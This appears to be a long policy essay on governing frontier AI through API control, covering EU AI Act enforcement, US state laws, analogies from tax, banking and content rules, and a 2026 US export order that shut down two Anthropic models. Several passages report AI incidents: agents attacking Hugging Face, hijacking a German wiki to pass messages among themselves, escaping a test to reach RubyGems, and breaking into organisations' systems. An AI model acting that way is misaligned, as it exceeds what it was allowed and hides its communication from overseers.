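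Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million risks up to €15 million. The fixed sum matters most for developers that publish their weights and earn little from them. *Article 101* sets the same limit for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, denying inspectors access and ignoring a request to withdraw a model. The company has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

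### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq, one set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

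OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, says the AI Office sent the requests after finding the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. If so, the requests are a good example of why a regulator needs the power to demand information.

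Requests are a mild use of these powers. The European Commission says it still prefers informal talks and may use its formal powers where talks are not enough. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the requests a necessary first step but said they could not enforce the Act on their own. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares enforcement of the AI Act with the Commission's enforcement of the EU law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year. A few months without a fine under the AI Act would therefore be weak evidence that the Commission is unwilling to impose one.

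The duty to report incidents has had a worse start. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but OpenAI publicly confirmed this one only in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a Commission spokesman would not disclose when OpenAI filed its report. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a second case, in which OpenAI filed no report. In May, its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and the Commission later acknowledged that the Act had required a report.

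Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that causes harm before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". But the Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the law can apply during testing if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's market, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

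Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules don't cover research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation focused on when a product enters the market.

Even if the Commission is right, a withdrawal order would do little about a model that isn't on the market, because the company could keep using it internally. An order to reduce the risk would make more sense. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested that regulators could require companies to restrict a model's internet access until they had fixed its safety problems.

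### State laws and a promise in Washington

The main US laws written specifically for frontier developers come from the states, although the federal government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and manage the dangers of using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble SB 53, has required developers to register since November 2026, with its main duties starting later.

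| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the most duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
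| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

A $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, unless it commits many violations. SB 53 also doesn't let officials order a company to withdraw a model. It relies mostly on publicity and on holding large developers to the safety frameworks they write for themselves.

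A company that writes its own rules can make them vague, which makes a breach hard to prove. In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the watchdog had misread the framework, but it also called the wording ambiguous.

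California added laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Outside auditors could help with this problem if they can inspect more than a company publishes and don't need to please that company to get their next contract. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

State reporting rules can exclude incidents that are serious warnings. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents like the one in which agents filled a German wiki with messages. SB 53 requires reports of incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the wiki incident. But such an incident can reveal a fault in a company's controls before anyone gets hurt.

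On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and carries no penalty for breaking it, so it creates no enforceable duty. Consumer protection law might still apply if a company misled the public about whether it was keeping its promises, but the duty not to mislead predates the accord.

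### What an API adds to a withdrawal order

The EU defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge", as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*. The definition doesn't mention APIs. Some open-source models are exempt from parts of the documentation rules, but according to Arab48 the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. SB 53 likewise applies to whoever trained the model. Moonshot can't avoid these duties just by publishing Kimi K3's weights, although regulators may find it hard to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

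Defenders of API control therefore can't count every legal duty on a provider as a benefit of the API. To isolate what the API adds, suppose the Commission finds in March that a model reliably helps people attack hospitals, and requires the provider to withdraw it from the EU.

If the provider serves the model through an API, it can block European accounts and tell its cloud hosts to do the same. This cuts off an attacker in Lyon, but also a bank there whose chatbot uses the model. Some users will get around the block by disguising their location, and the model will still be available outside Europe unless the provider withdraws it worldwide. But no customer has a copy of the weights, so the company can carry out the order without tracking anyone down. The Commission can check compliance by trying to use the model.

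Suppose the provider published the weights in January, and people in the EU downloaded 50,000 copies. Taking the file down would stop some new downloads but leave those copies working. The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it, and the provider can do none of these to a file on a stranger's computer.

Before release, the two models are in much the same legal position, because the Commission could keep either off the market through an interim measure. A company can't avoid this by offering its model for free, because the Act's definition of making a model available, quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes free distribution in the course of business.

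| What the government wants to do | Model behind an API | Model people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Make the developer publish safety information | Yes | Yes |
| Fine the developer for a breach | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect the model | Yes, through the provider | Yes, with its own copy |
| See how people use it | Yes, through the provider's records | Only by investigating users or their hosts |
| Improve the safeguards for everyone | Yes | Only for people who install the new version |
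| Take it away from current users | Yes | No |

A regulator can do much of its work without an API if it finds a danger before release, but dangerous uses often become apparent only after many people have the model.

The Commission can spare honest users such as the bank in Lyon by restricting only the dangerous capability, if the provider can separate it from the rest of the model.

### Models, uses or companies

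Most duties don't depend on an API, so lawmakers still have to decide what those duties should apply to. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, compares three options. A law can regulate particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis; models, such as those trained with more than a certain amount of computation; or the companies that develop the most capable models.

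Ball and Ramakrishnan favoured regulating companies to address frontier risks. Rules about uses can burden thousands of businesses that didn't build the model and know little about how it works. Rules about models depend on technical thresholds that can quickly become outdated, as when developers improve performance by giving a model more computation while it answers. Some of the most serious risks also come from how a company behaves, including how well it protects its weights and what it does with unreleased models. Lawmakers could identify which companies to regulate by their annual spending on AI research and development.

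The summer's incidents support this argument, because they happened inside companies testing their own models. But a spending threshold could exclude a small company with a dangerous model. DeepSeek seems to have nearly matched GPT-5 with far less computation, and a company that relied on distillation might spend even less.

Existing laws mix these approaches. Suppose two companies each train a model with 3 × 10^26 calculations, and one has annual revenue of $2 billion and the other $100 million. California requires both to publish a report on their model, but only the company with the higher revenue must publish a safety framework. The EU presumes that both models carry systemic risk, regardless of revenue.

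The choice also affects how much an API helps the regulator. An API helps most in enforcing a law against particular uses, because the provider can see what its customers do. It makes the least difference to a law about how a company secures its servers or tests its models, since officials would inspect the company in the same way if it gave every finished model away.

### Too few inspectors and too little information

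The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express. In July, the EU announced 38 more posts for monitoring AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported. The office's staff deal with dozens of companies and also have duties beyond frontier models. Christoph describes the unit responsible for models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of outside experts who can evaluate such models as even smaller. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommends having at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

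To protect its independence, the Commission has to consider any contracts an outside expert has had with the provider in the past year, along with other ties. This can make suitable experts hard to find, because people who understand frontier models well have often worked for the companies that build them.

Officials also depend on those companies for information. In May, before the Commission's powers took effect, its spokesman said OpenAI had offered access to a model, but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to KFGO. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months for a chance to test Anthropic's Mythos, following American export-control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The Commission can now fine a company that refuses access, but a fine doesn't solve the problem if the company's own government forbids it to cooperate.

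Formal access also doesn't guarantee that inspectors will find the problem, because the company usually knows better than they do which model and which abilities to test. Pandit pointed out that a provider can respond to an order by saying it has fixed the fault or replaced the model. Officials would then have to test the repair or start again with the new model.

The AI Office can also learn about breaches through a complaint tool, a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An employee could reveal an incident that a company failed to report, and an application builder could complain that a provider had withheld information the builder needed. But the Act gives nobody a general right to use a model, so neither a company that lost access as Windsurf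 did nor the engineer in Chile would have an obvious ground for complaint.

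## Evidence from other industries that regulation builds on private power

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against model providers only since August 2026, which is too recent to judge whether a state can govern AI well through the companies that sell it. But governments have used private firms to enforce other laws for decades. They collect income tax through employers, fight fraud through banks and police speech through social networks, and researchers have measured some of the results.

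Shevlane defended API control partly by arguing that states rarely create the means of enforcing a law from nothing. The record of other industries mostly supports him. Using power that private firms already have can make enforcement much cheaper. But it can also entrench that power or make the state dependent on the firms it regulates, and any of these three effects can occur without the others.

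### What regulators lack

*Analysing Regulatory Space* (Scott, 2001) explains why a state that can make laws still needs help from the firms it regulates. Regulating an industry means setting standards, checking whether firms meet them and correcting those that don't. This takes information, money and organisation as well as legal authority, and many public and private bodies usually hold a share of each. A regulator may have the power to act against a company but need that company's records to prove its case. In Britain, ministers often keep the power to remove a licence, and courts often keep the power to fine. Scott calls the result "negotiated interdependence", because even the regulator has to bargain.

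Private bodies can also regulate without help from the state. Firms set standards for their suppliers by contract and check that the suppliers meet them. When New Zealand privatised its national telephone company, Telecom New Zealand, it created no special regulator for the industry. An official investigation later concluded that the company had in effect become the regulator of the market. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2020. No law determined which GPT-3 applications to allow, so the company decided.

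Scott recommends that governments build on existing control instead of trying to remove it. For example, a government could make a firm set up a compliance department that its ordinary managers don't run, or let consumer groups enforce the rules in court. He concedes that his theory can't be used to predict which arrangement will work in a particular industry.

States sometimes build the means of enforcement themselves. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott, who studied the hill peoples Shevlane discusses, described how governments surveyed land and imposed permanent surnames so that officials could tax and conscript people. Such projects can take generations, so states have good reason to use records that somebody already keeps.

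### Employers and income tax

Income tax is the best-measured example. An employer already records what it pays each worker, so the state can require it to report that figure and deduct the tax before paying the wages. If the worker declares less, the tax authority can compare the two figures and spot the difference. But someone who sells second-hand furniture for cash may have the only record of her income, which leaves the authority nothing to compare her declaration with.

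Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, tested how much this matters in Denmark. From a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers, officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, a random selection of people from both groups received letters threatening an audit.

The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties, such as employers and banks, reported, but a lot on self-reported income. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, an earlier version of the study, put the rates at 0.3% and 37%. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so evasion was low overall.

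The risk of detection explains at least part of the gap between employees and shopkeepers, even if employees are also more honest. The threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but made no difference to the income that third parties had reported. People who declared more after a threat were probably holding some back because they thought nobody would notice.

The American figures are similar. The US tax authority, the IRS (2024), projected that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes voluntarily and on time, about 15% of what they owed. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, writes that Americans misreport about 1% of their wages, from which employers withhold tax, but about 55% of the income on which the IRS gets little or no information from anyone else, such as income from a cash business.

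Tax withholding seems to improve compliance, as does third-party reporting. The IRS estimated that for 2014 to 2016, people misreported about 6% of the income that third parties reported in full but didn't withhold tax from, such as interest and dividends.

The American numbers are estimates based on fairly old data. The IRS based its projection for 2022 largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and Johnson notes that it has delayed the next update. Auditors also miss some evasion, and the IRS is working on a better way to estimate how much, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. But better estimates are unlikely to close a gap as wide as 1% to 55%.

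Reporting by employers works partly because employers and workers have different interests. A worker saves tax by declaring less, but her employer deducts wages from its taxable profit, so it has no reason to understate them. The two could still collude by agreeing on cash payments. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez argued in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016) that collusion is difficult in large firms because any one of their many employees could reveal the fraud.

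### Banks and spam

Unlike most employers, sellers of illegal goods hide from the state. In 2011, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced the businesses that used junk email to sell medicines, herbal remedies, fake luxury watches and pirated software. The researchers bought goods from the advertised websites and used the card transactions to identify the banks that received the money.

Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases for which there was transaction data. Three banks served the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam in the study. That figure is a share of advertising, not sales, and it assumes that each seller used the same bank for all its websites, which the test purchases mostly supported.

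The sellers relied on a few companies for other services too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web addresses, but a seller could replace an address for less than a dollar and rent new servers cheaply and quickly. A new account for card payments took at least five days to arrange, and often longer. The seller also paid fees and risked losing money that the payment company held as security. Because sellers couldn't easily replace their banks, payments were the best place to intervene.

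Owners of well-known brands soon put this to use. They bought from the websites, identified the bank and complained to the card network, such as Visa, which can penalise banks that break its rules. Researchers kept placing their own orders until mid-2012, and compared the accounts that had drawn complaints with those that hadn't. This is what they found the next time they tried to buy from a seller whose account had gone out of use:

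| Result of the next purchase | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 36% | 11% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 46% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints drove sellers away from their banks, but most sellers found another bank. Moving was expensive, since a seller could forfeit more than $1 million held by its old bank. Complaints did more damage to the trade in pirated software, where one large manufacturer pursued every new account the sellers opened. By late 2011, people on the sellers' own forums wrote that all the software programmes had closed. The complaints may not have been the only cause, because a Latvian bank that handled many of these payments got into serious trouble at about the same time.

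The sellers also learned to recognise investigators. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment processors that built systems to block test purchases while letting real customers' orders through. Without a test purchase, an investigator doesn't know which bank to complain about.

Payment restrictions deterred some customers more easily than sellers. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked database of vDOS, a service that customers paid to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The records cover July 2014 to July 2016, during which researchers and police disrupted such services' access to PayPal. vDOS and many of its rivals switched to Bitcoin. Although anyone can get Bitcoin, customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch too. A small obstacle seems to have been enough to make many of them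 stop using vDOS, though some may have bought attacks elsewhere.

The brand owners used the card networks' private rules, mostly without the state's help. Governments can also act against the payment companies directly. The US Federal Trade Commission has brought 43 federal lawsuits and one administrative case since 2001 against companies and people who process card payments, according to Truth in Advertising, a consumer organisation. In the lawsuits, the FTC accused processors of helping merchants hide fraud or ignoring signs of it.

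### Customers whom banks dropped

Most countries also require banks to guard against money laundering by checking who their customers are and reporting suspicious payments. A bank that fails to do so can face a huge penalty, as HSBC did in 2012 when it agreed to pay $1.9 billion to settle American charges. Banks usually face no penalty for turning away an honest customer.

Suppose a small money transfer business earns its bank $2,000 a year, but monitoring the account properly costs the bank $5,000. The bank loses money on that account even if the business is honest. Closing the accounts of all such businesses, which bankers call "de-risking", would be cheaper than finding out which ones are breaking the law.

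In 2013, Barclays told about 250 money transfer businesses that it would close their accounts. One of them was Dahabshiil, the largest service for sending money to Somalia, where many families lived on money from relatives abroad and hardly any banks operated. Dahabshiil had no general right to a bank account, so it argued in the High Court in London that Barclays had abused a dominant position in the market. The court ordered Barclays to keep the account open until a trial. The two settled in 2014, before the trial, and Dahabshiil got time to make other arrangements.

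Banks have also withdrawn from whole countries. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements reported in 2020 that the number of active correspondent banks, which handle payments for banks abroad, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Banks withdrew most from countries with weak government and poor controls on illicit money. Low profits also played a part, so money-laundering rules don't explain the whole decline.

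Officials may push banks to do more than the law requires. In 2013, the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that served fraudulent merchants. According to a hearing record (U.S. Congress, 2018), some processors knew that merchants were taking money unlawfully from people's accounts, and some banks ignored it. But a bank regulator had also published a list of high-risk businesses that included lawful ones, such as gun sellers and payday lenders. Payday lenders complained that banks were closing their accounts under official pressure, and the department ended the operation in 2017.

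Payment companies also exclude people for reasons of their own. PayPal announced in 2003 that it would stop handling payments for lawful adult material. People in the adult industry have since reported that banks and payment platforms closed their accounts or seized their money without warning, explanation or legal remedy. A company that a state relies on to exclude criminals may therefore exclude many other people too.

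### Germany's law on illegal posts

Social networks faced a similar incentive under Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which took full effect in January 2018. After a complaint, a large network had to remove an obviously illegal post within 24 hours and most other illegal posts within a week. Networks that persistently failed to do so could be fined up to €50 million. The law set no fine for removing a lawful post, so critics predicted that networks would delete anything doubtful. Within days of the law taking full effect, Twitter had blocked the account of a satirical magazine that had parodied a far-right politician.

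The networks' first reports, for January to June 2018, didn't support the simplest version of that prediction. YouTube received complaints about roughly 215,000 items and removed 27% of them. Twitter received about 265,000 complaints and acted on 11%. Facebook received complaints about only 1,704 items and removed 21%.

It isn't possible to tell from these figures how many of the removed posts were lawful. The figures also leave out much of what the networks deleted. Facebook checked posts against its own worldwide rules first and considered German law only if a post passed. It also made its form for legal complaints hard to find, and in 2019 the German authorities fined it €2 million for reporting too few complaints.

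Later studies reached very different conclusions about removal. The Future of Free Speech, a research group that campaigns against censorship, examined comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in 2023. It concluded in 2024 that more than 98% of those in Germany had been lawful. But outsiders can't see who deleted a comment. Commenters or the people running the pages may have deleted some, and the networks may have removed others as spam, so the figure doesn't measure the law's effect.

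The economists Jiménez-Durán, Müller and Schwarz studied the benefits of NetzDG instead. They found that hateful posts about refugees became less common after the law took effect, and that attacks on refugees fell more in places with many users of far-right social media. The law may thus have reduced violence and also suppressed some lawful speech, and measuring one effect doesn't show how large the other is.

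Germany later gave users more protection. A 2021 amendment to NetzDG let them ask a network to reconsider its decision. That July, the country's highest civil court held that Facebook must tell users when it removes a post and, before suspending an account, must normally tell the user why and allow a reply. The court based these duties on contract law, and they applied even when Facebook was enforcing its own rules. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of NetzDG.

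### How rules can favour large firms

Banks and social networks passed some of the burden of regulation on to their users. Regulation can also change which companies survive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became enforceable in May 2018. Websites often send visitors' data to outside technology vendors, which place advertisements or count visits. Under the GDPR, a website could be held responsible if one of its vendors mishandled that data.

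Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), they reported that websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15% within a week. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration rose by 17%. Most of the rise was among vendors that used personal data, and Google and Facebook gained share.

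The study measured concentration with a standard index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. If two firms each have 50% of a market, the index is 50² + 50² = 5,000. If one of them grows to 70%, the index rises by 16%, to 70² + 30² = 5,800. The increase after the GDPR was therefore substantial.

By the end of 2018, both the use of vendors and their overall concentration had returned to about pre-GDPR levels. Concentration stayed higher among advertising vendors, the group regulators watched most closely. The GDPR reduced the sharing of personal data at first, as its supporters wanted, but small vendors lost more of the business than large ones.

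Regulators can entrench firms more directly by giving them an official role. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began basing some financial rules on ratings from credit rating agencies it recognised. Borrowers then had an extra reason to pay those agencies for ratings, and newcomers struggled without recognition. After the agencies badly misjudged mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told federal regulators in 2010 to remove references to ratings from their rules. The three largest agencies still issue the great majority of ratings. The official role probably isn't the only reason, since investors also prefer ratings they already know.

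### When the state needs the firm

A state can come to depend on a firm even if the law does not increase the firm's market share. *The Invisible Handshake* (2003), by the legal scholars Michael Birnhack and Niva Elkin-Koren, describes one way this happens. Governments at first left much of the internet to the market, and companies built systems for their own purposes that could identify users and record what they did. When governments became more worried about security, especially after the attacks of September 2001, these systems were already there for them to use.

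Birnhack and Elkin-Koren called the relationship a handshake because the companies often cooperated willingly. It was invisible because informal cooperation leaves little for a court to review. For example, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let internet providers volunteer customers' messages to officials if the providers reasonably believed someone's life was in immediate danger. Officials usually need legal authority that a judge can examine to demand messages, but a company that volunteers them may never have to explain itself to the customer.

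Both sides can gain from such an arrangement. In 2008, after reports that American telephone companies had helped the government monitor calls without warrants, Congress protected the companies from lawsuits over the monitoring. Officials who get useful help from a few large firms also have less reason to break those firms up. Birnhack and Elkin-Koren support their argument with examples rather than measurements, so their article can't establish how common such bargains are.

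British Telecom (BT) became powerful in a more ordinary way, by largely regulating itself and serving as the government's main adviser on telecommunications before its privatisation in 1984. According to Scott, little changed in the first years of its new regulator, Oftel. When Oftel objected to BT's conduct, BT effectively decided whether it had broken the terms of its licence. BT changed its conduct if it agreed that it had, but otherwise Oftel had little prospect of enforcing its own view. BT also used negotiations over its licence to make the rules more complicated and harder to enforce.

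Scholars call a regulator captured when it serves a firm's interests instead of the public's. BT got its way without corrupting anyone, because it had more information and better professional advice than Oftel. The government also had mixed motives, because the Treasury owned almost half of BT's shares until the early 1990s and wanted to sell them at a good price. The relationship began to change only when the government fully opened the market to competitors in 1991 and 1992.

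Scott argues that capture is harder when several bodies share the power to regulate. His example is Britain's privately run prisons. If a company won over the official who monitored its prison, the national inspectorate, official visitors or charities that campaign for prisoners could still expose the problem.

### What carries over to AI

The tax results are the most impressive of these, but an employer reports a number that it had to record anyway, while a provider that screens requests has to judge a stranger's intentions. German social networks could at least read the whole post they were judging, yet researchers still disagree about how many lawful posts they removed.

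Some duties on AI companies are closer to wage reporting. A company can record who holds an account, when an incident happened and how much computation it used to train a model. If a developer rents its computers, the cloud host also has a record of how much computing it sold. The host could report that amount to a regulator, as an employer reports wages, and the regulator could check the developer's figure against it. This check isn't available when a developer owns its data centres. It would also work less well where the host has invested billions in the developer, because both might then gain from the same false figure.

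The small number of frontier providers makes enforcement easier, as the small number of banks willing to serve spam sellers did. But a seller that switches banks still has to follow the card network's rules, while no comparable network can bar a customer from every AI provider. Open-weight models don't require a provider. Both facts make Kraakman's condition about alternatives harder to meet. Casual misusers of AI resemble the customers who gave up on vDOS when it stopped taking PayPal, and they may not bother to install an open model. Professional criminals are more like the spam sellers, most of whom found another bank.

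Providers could close part of that gap by sharing lists of the customers they ban. This would stop more criminals, but mistakes would be much more serious. The engineer in Chile could lose access to every leading model because one company misread her request.

Like Dahabshiil, she is a small customer in a distant country, and her work on security flaws is expensive to check and earns the provider little. A provider that risked a fine for helping attackers would be as tempted as a bank to drop her. Closing her account over that work would also take away the model's help with translation and ordinary programming. But a provider, unlike a bank closing an account, can block one kind of request and leave the rest available. The duties that the German court placed on Facebook would also suit account closures, which are far less common than blocked requests and do more harm to each customer.

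Compliance costs probably matter less at the frontier than they did among web vendors, because training costs already exclude most companies. The GDPR evidence suggests a different risk, that customers will favor large providers. A European bank worried about its own legal position may choose OpenAI over a small developer because OpenAI has more lawyers and better compliance documents, even though the law allows either. An exemption for small developers, like the one in California's SB 53, wouldn't prevent this and might make those developers look less safe. Competition authorities could check whether this happens by recording which models businesses used before and after new duties took effect, as Johnson and his colleagues did for websites.

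AI also changes faster than payroll. An employer's duty to report wages can stay much the same for decades, but the spammers' banks changed within months of the first study. If open models catch up, a regulator that relies on the API providers' records could need another source of information almost as quickly.

Oftel grew stronger once BT had serious competitors. Frontier AI has had competing developers from the start, so a regulator can compare companies' accounts of what is technically possible. Authority is also spread among the AI Office, American state attorneys general, government testing institutes and outside auditors, which should make capture harder, as it does in the prisons Scott describes. But a prison visitor needs no industry experience to recognise a dirty cell, while the bodies that oversee AI all have to recruit from the same small group of experts, many of whom used to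 work for the developers.

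## The June 2026 order that shut down two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both off for every customer in the world. The record of employers and banks can only suggest what a government might achieve through an AI provider. This case is the clearest test so far of whether API control makes a model governable.

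### Ten days in June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of frontier models. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models had cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with officials.

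The order said that nothing in its section on the review authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The limit covered only that section, and another clause preserved every power agencies already had under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June, before the review scheme existed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American and British officials, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours before the release trying to get past Fable's safeguards. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the US government had approved the release.

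The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's investor and cloud host, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Accounts of what followed differ. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Anthropic didn't mention this in its statement. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness and believed the affair was a misunderstanding.

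Commerce sent its letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic announced the shutdown that night, and its other models stayed available.

### A licence requirement for one company

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Congress gave it this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through regulations. To change these regulations, BIS often has to publish a proposal and wait for comments. It can act much faster by sending one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a licence for a particular kind of export.

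Commerce had fairly regularly used such letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one applied to every foreign national in the world, a scope the article calls unprecedented. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)).

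Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither provision fits the order well. The first covers a short list of countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians. On the second, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same part of the Act, and on what basis it could skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026)).

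Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said at a hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS can require a licence without their formal agreement.

### Whether an answer can be an export

A licence requirement for exports applies to Fable's users only if letting someone use Fable is an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rule doesn't cover American citizens or permanent residents. It makes sense for a foreign engineer who studies a secret design in Boston, since she can later take what she has learned home.

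An API customer receives only answers, and BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. It had also explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release, because potential access reveals nothing. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House would have had little need for the bill if existing law already covered such use.

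The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota published an early analysis three days after the shutdown. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework plausible on its face and said this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. How far its authority reached depended on what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. He considered three possibilities, which would affect people from Chile as follows:

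| What counts as the export | Customer in Chile | Chilean customer in Boston on a work visa | Chilean employee of Anthropic who handles the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Dangerous answers | Covered for those answers | Covered for those answers | Covered |
| Any use of the model | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The law fits model weights best, but controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein pointed out that those staff might include the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. In the longer term, such a rule would make it hard for American AI companies to hire from abroad.

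The regulations also define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for carrying out cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such software might count as technology. But most of Fable's answers had nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein thought this depended on a factual question that the two sides disputed.

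The Harvard Law Review essay is more sceptical, objecting that Lutnick's letter named the models but didn't identify any particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone make. It predicts that Commerce will instead argue that access amounts to a release because it makes distillation possible.

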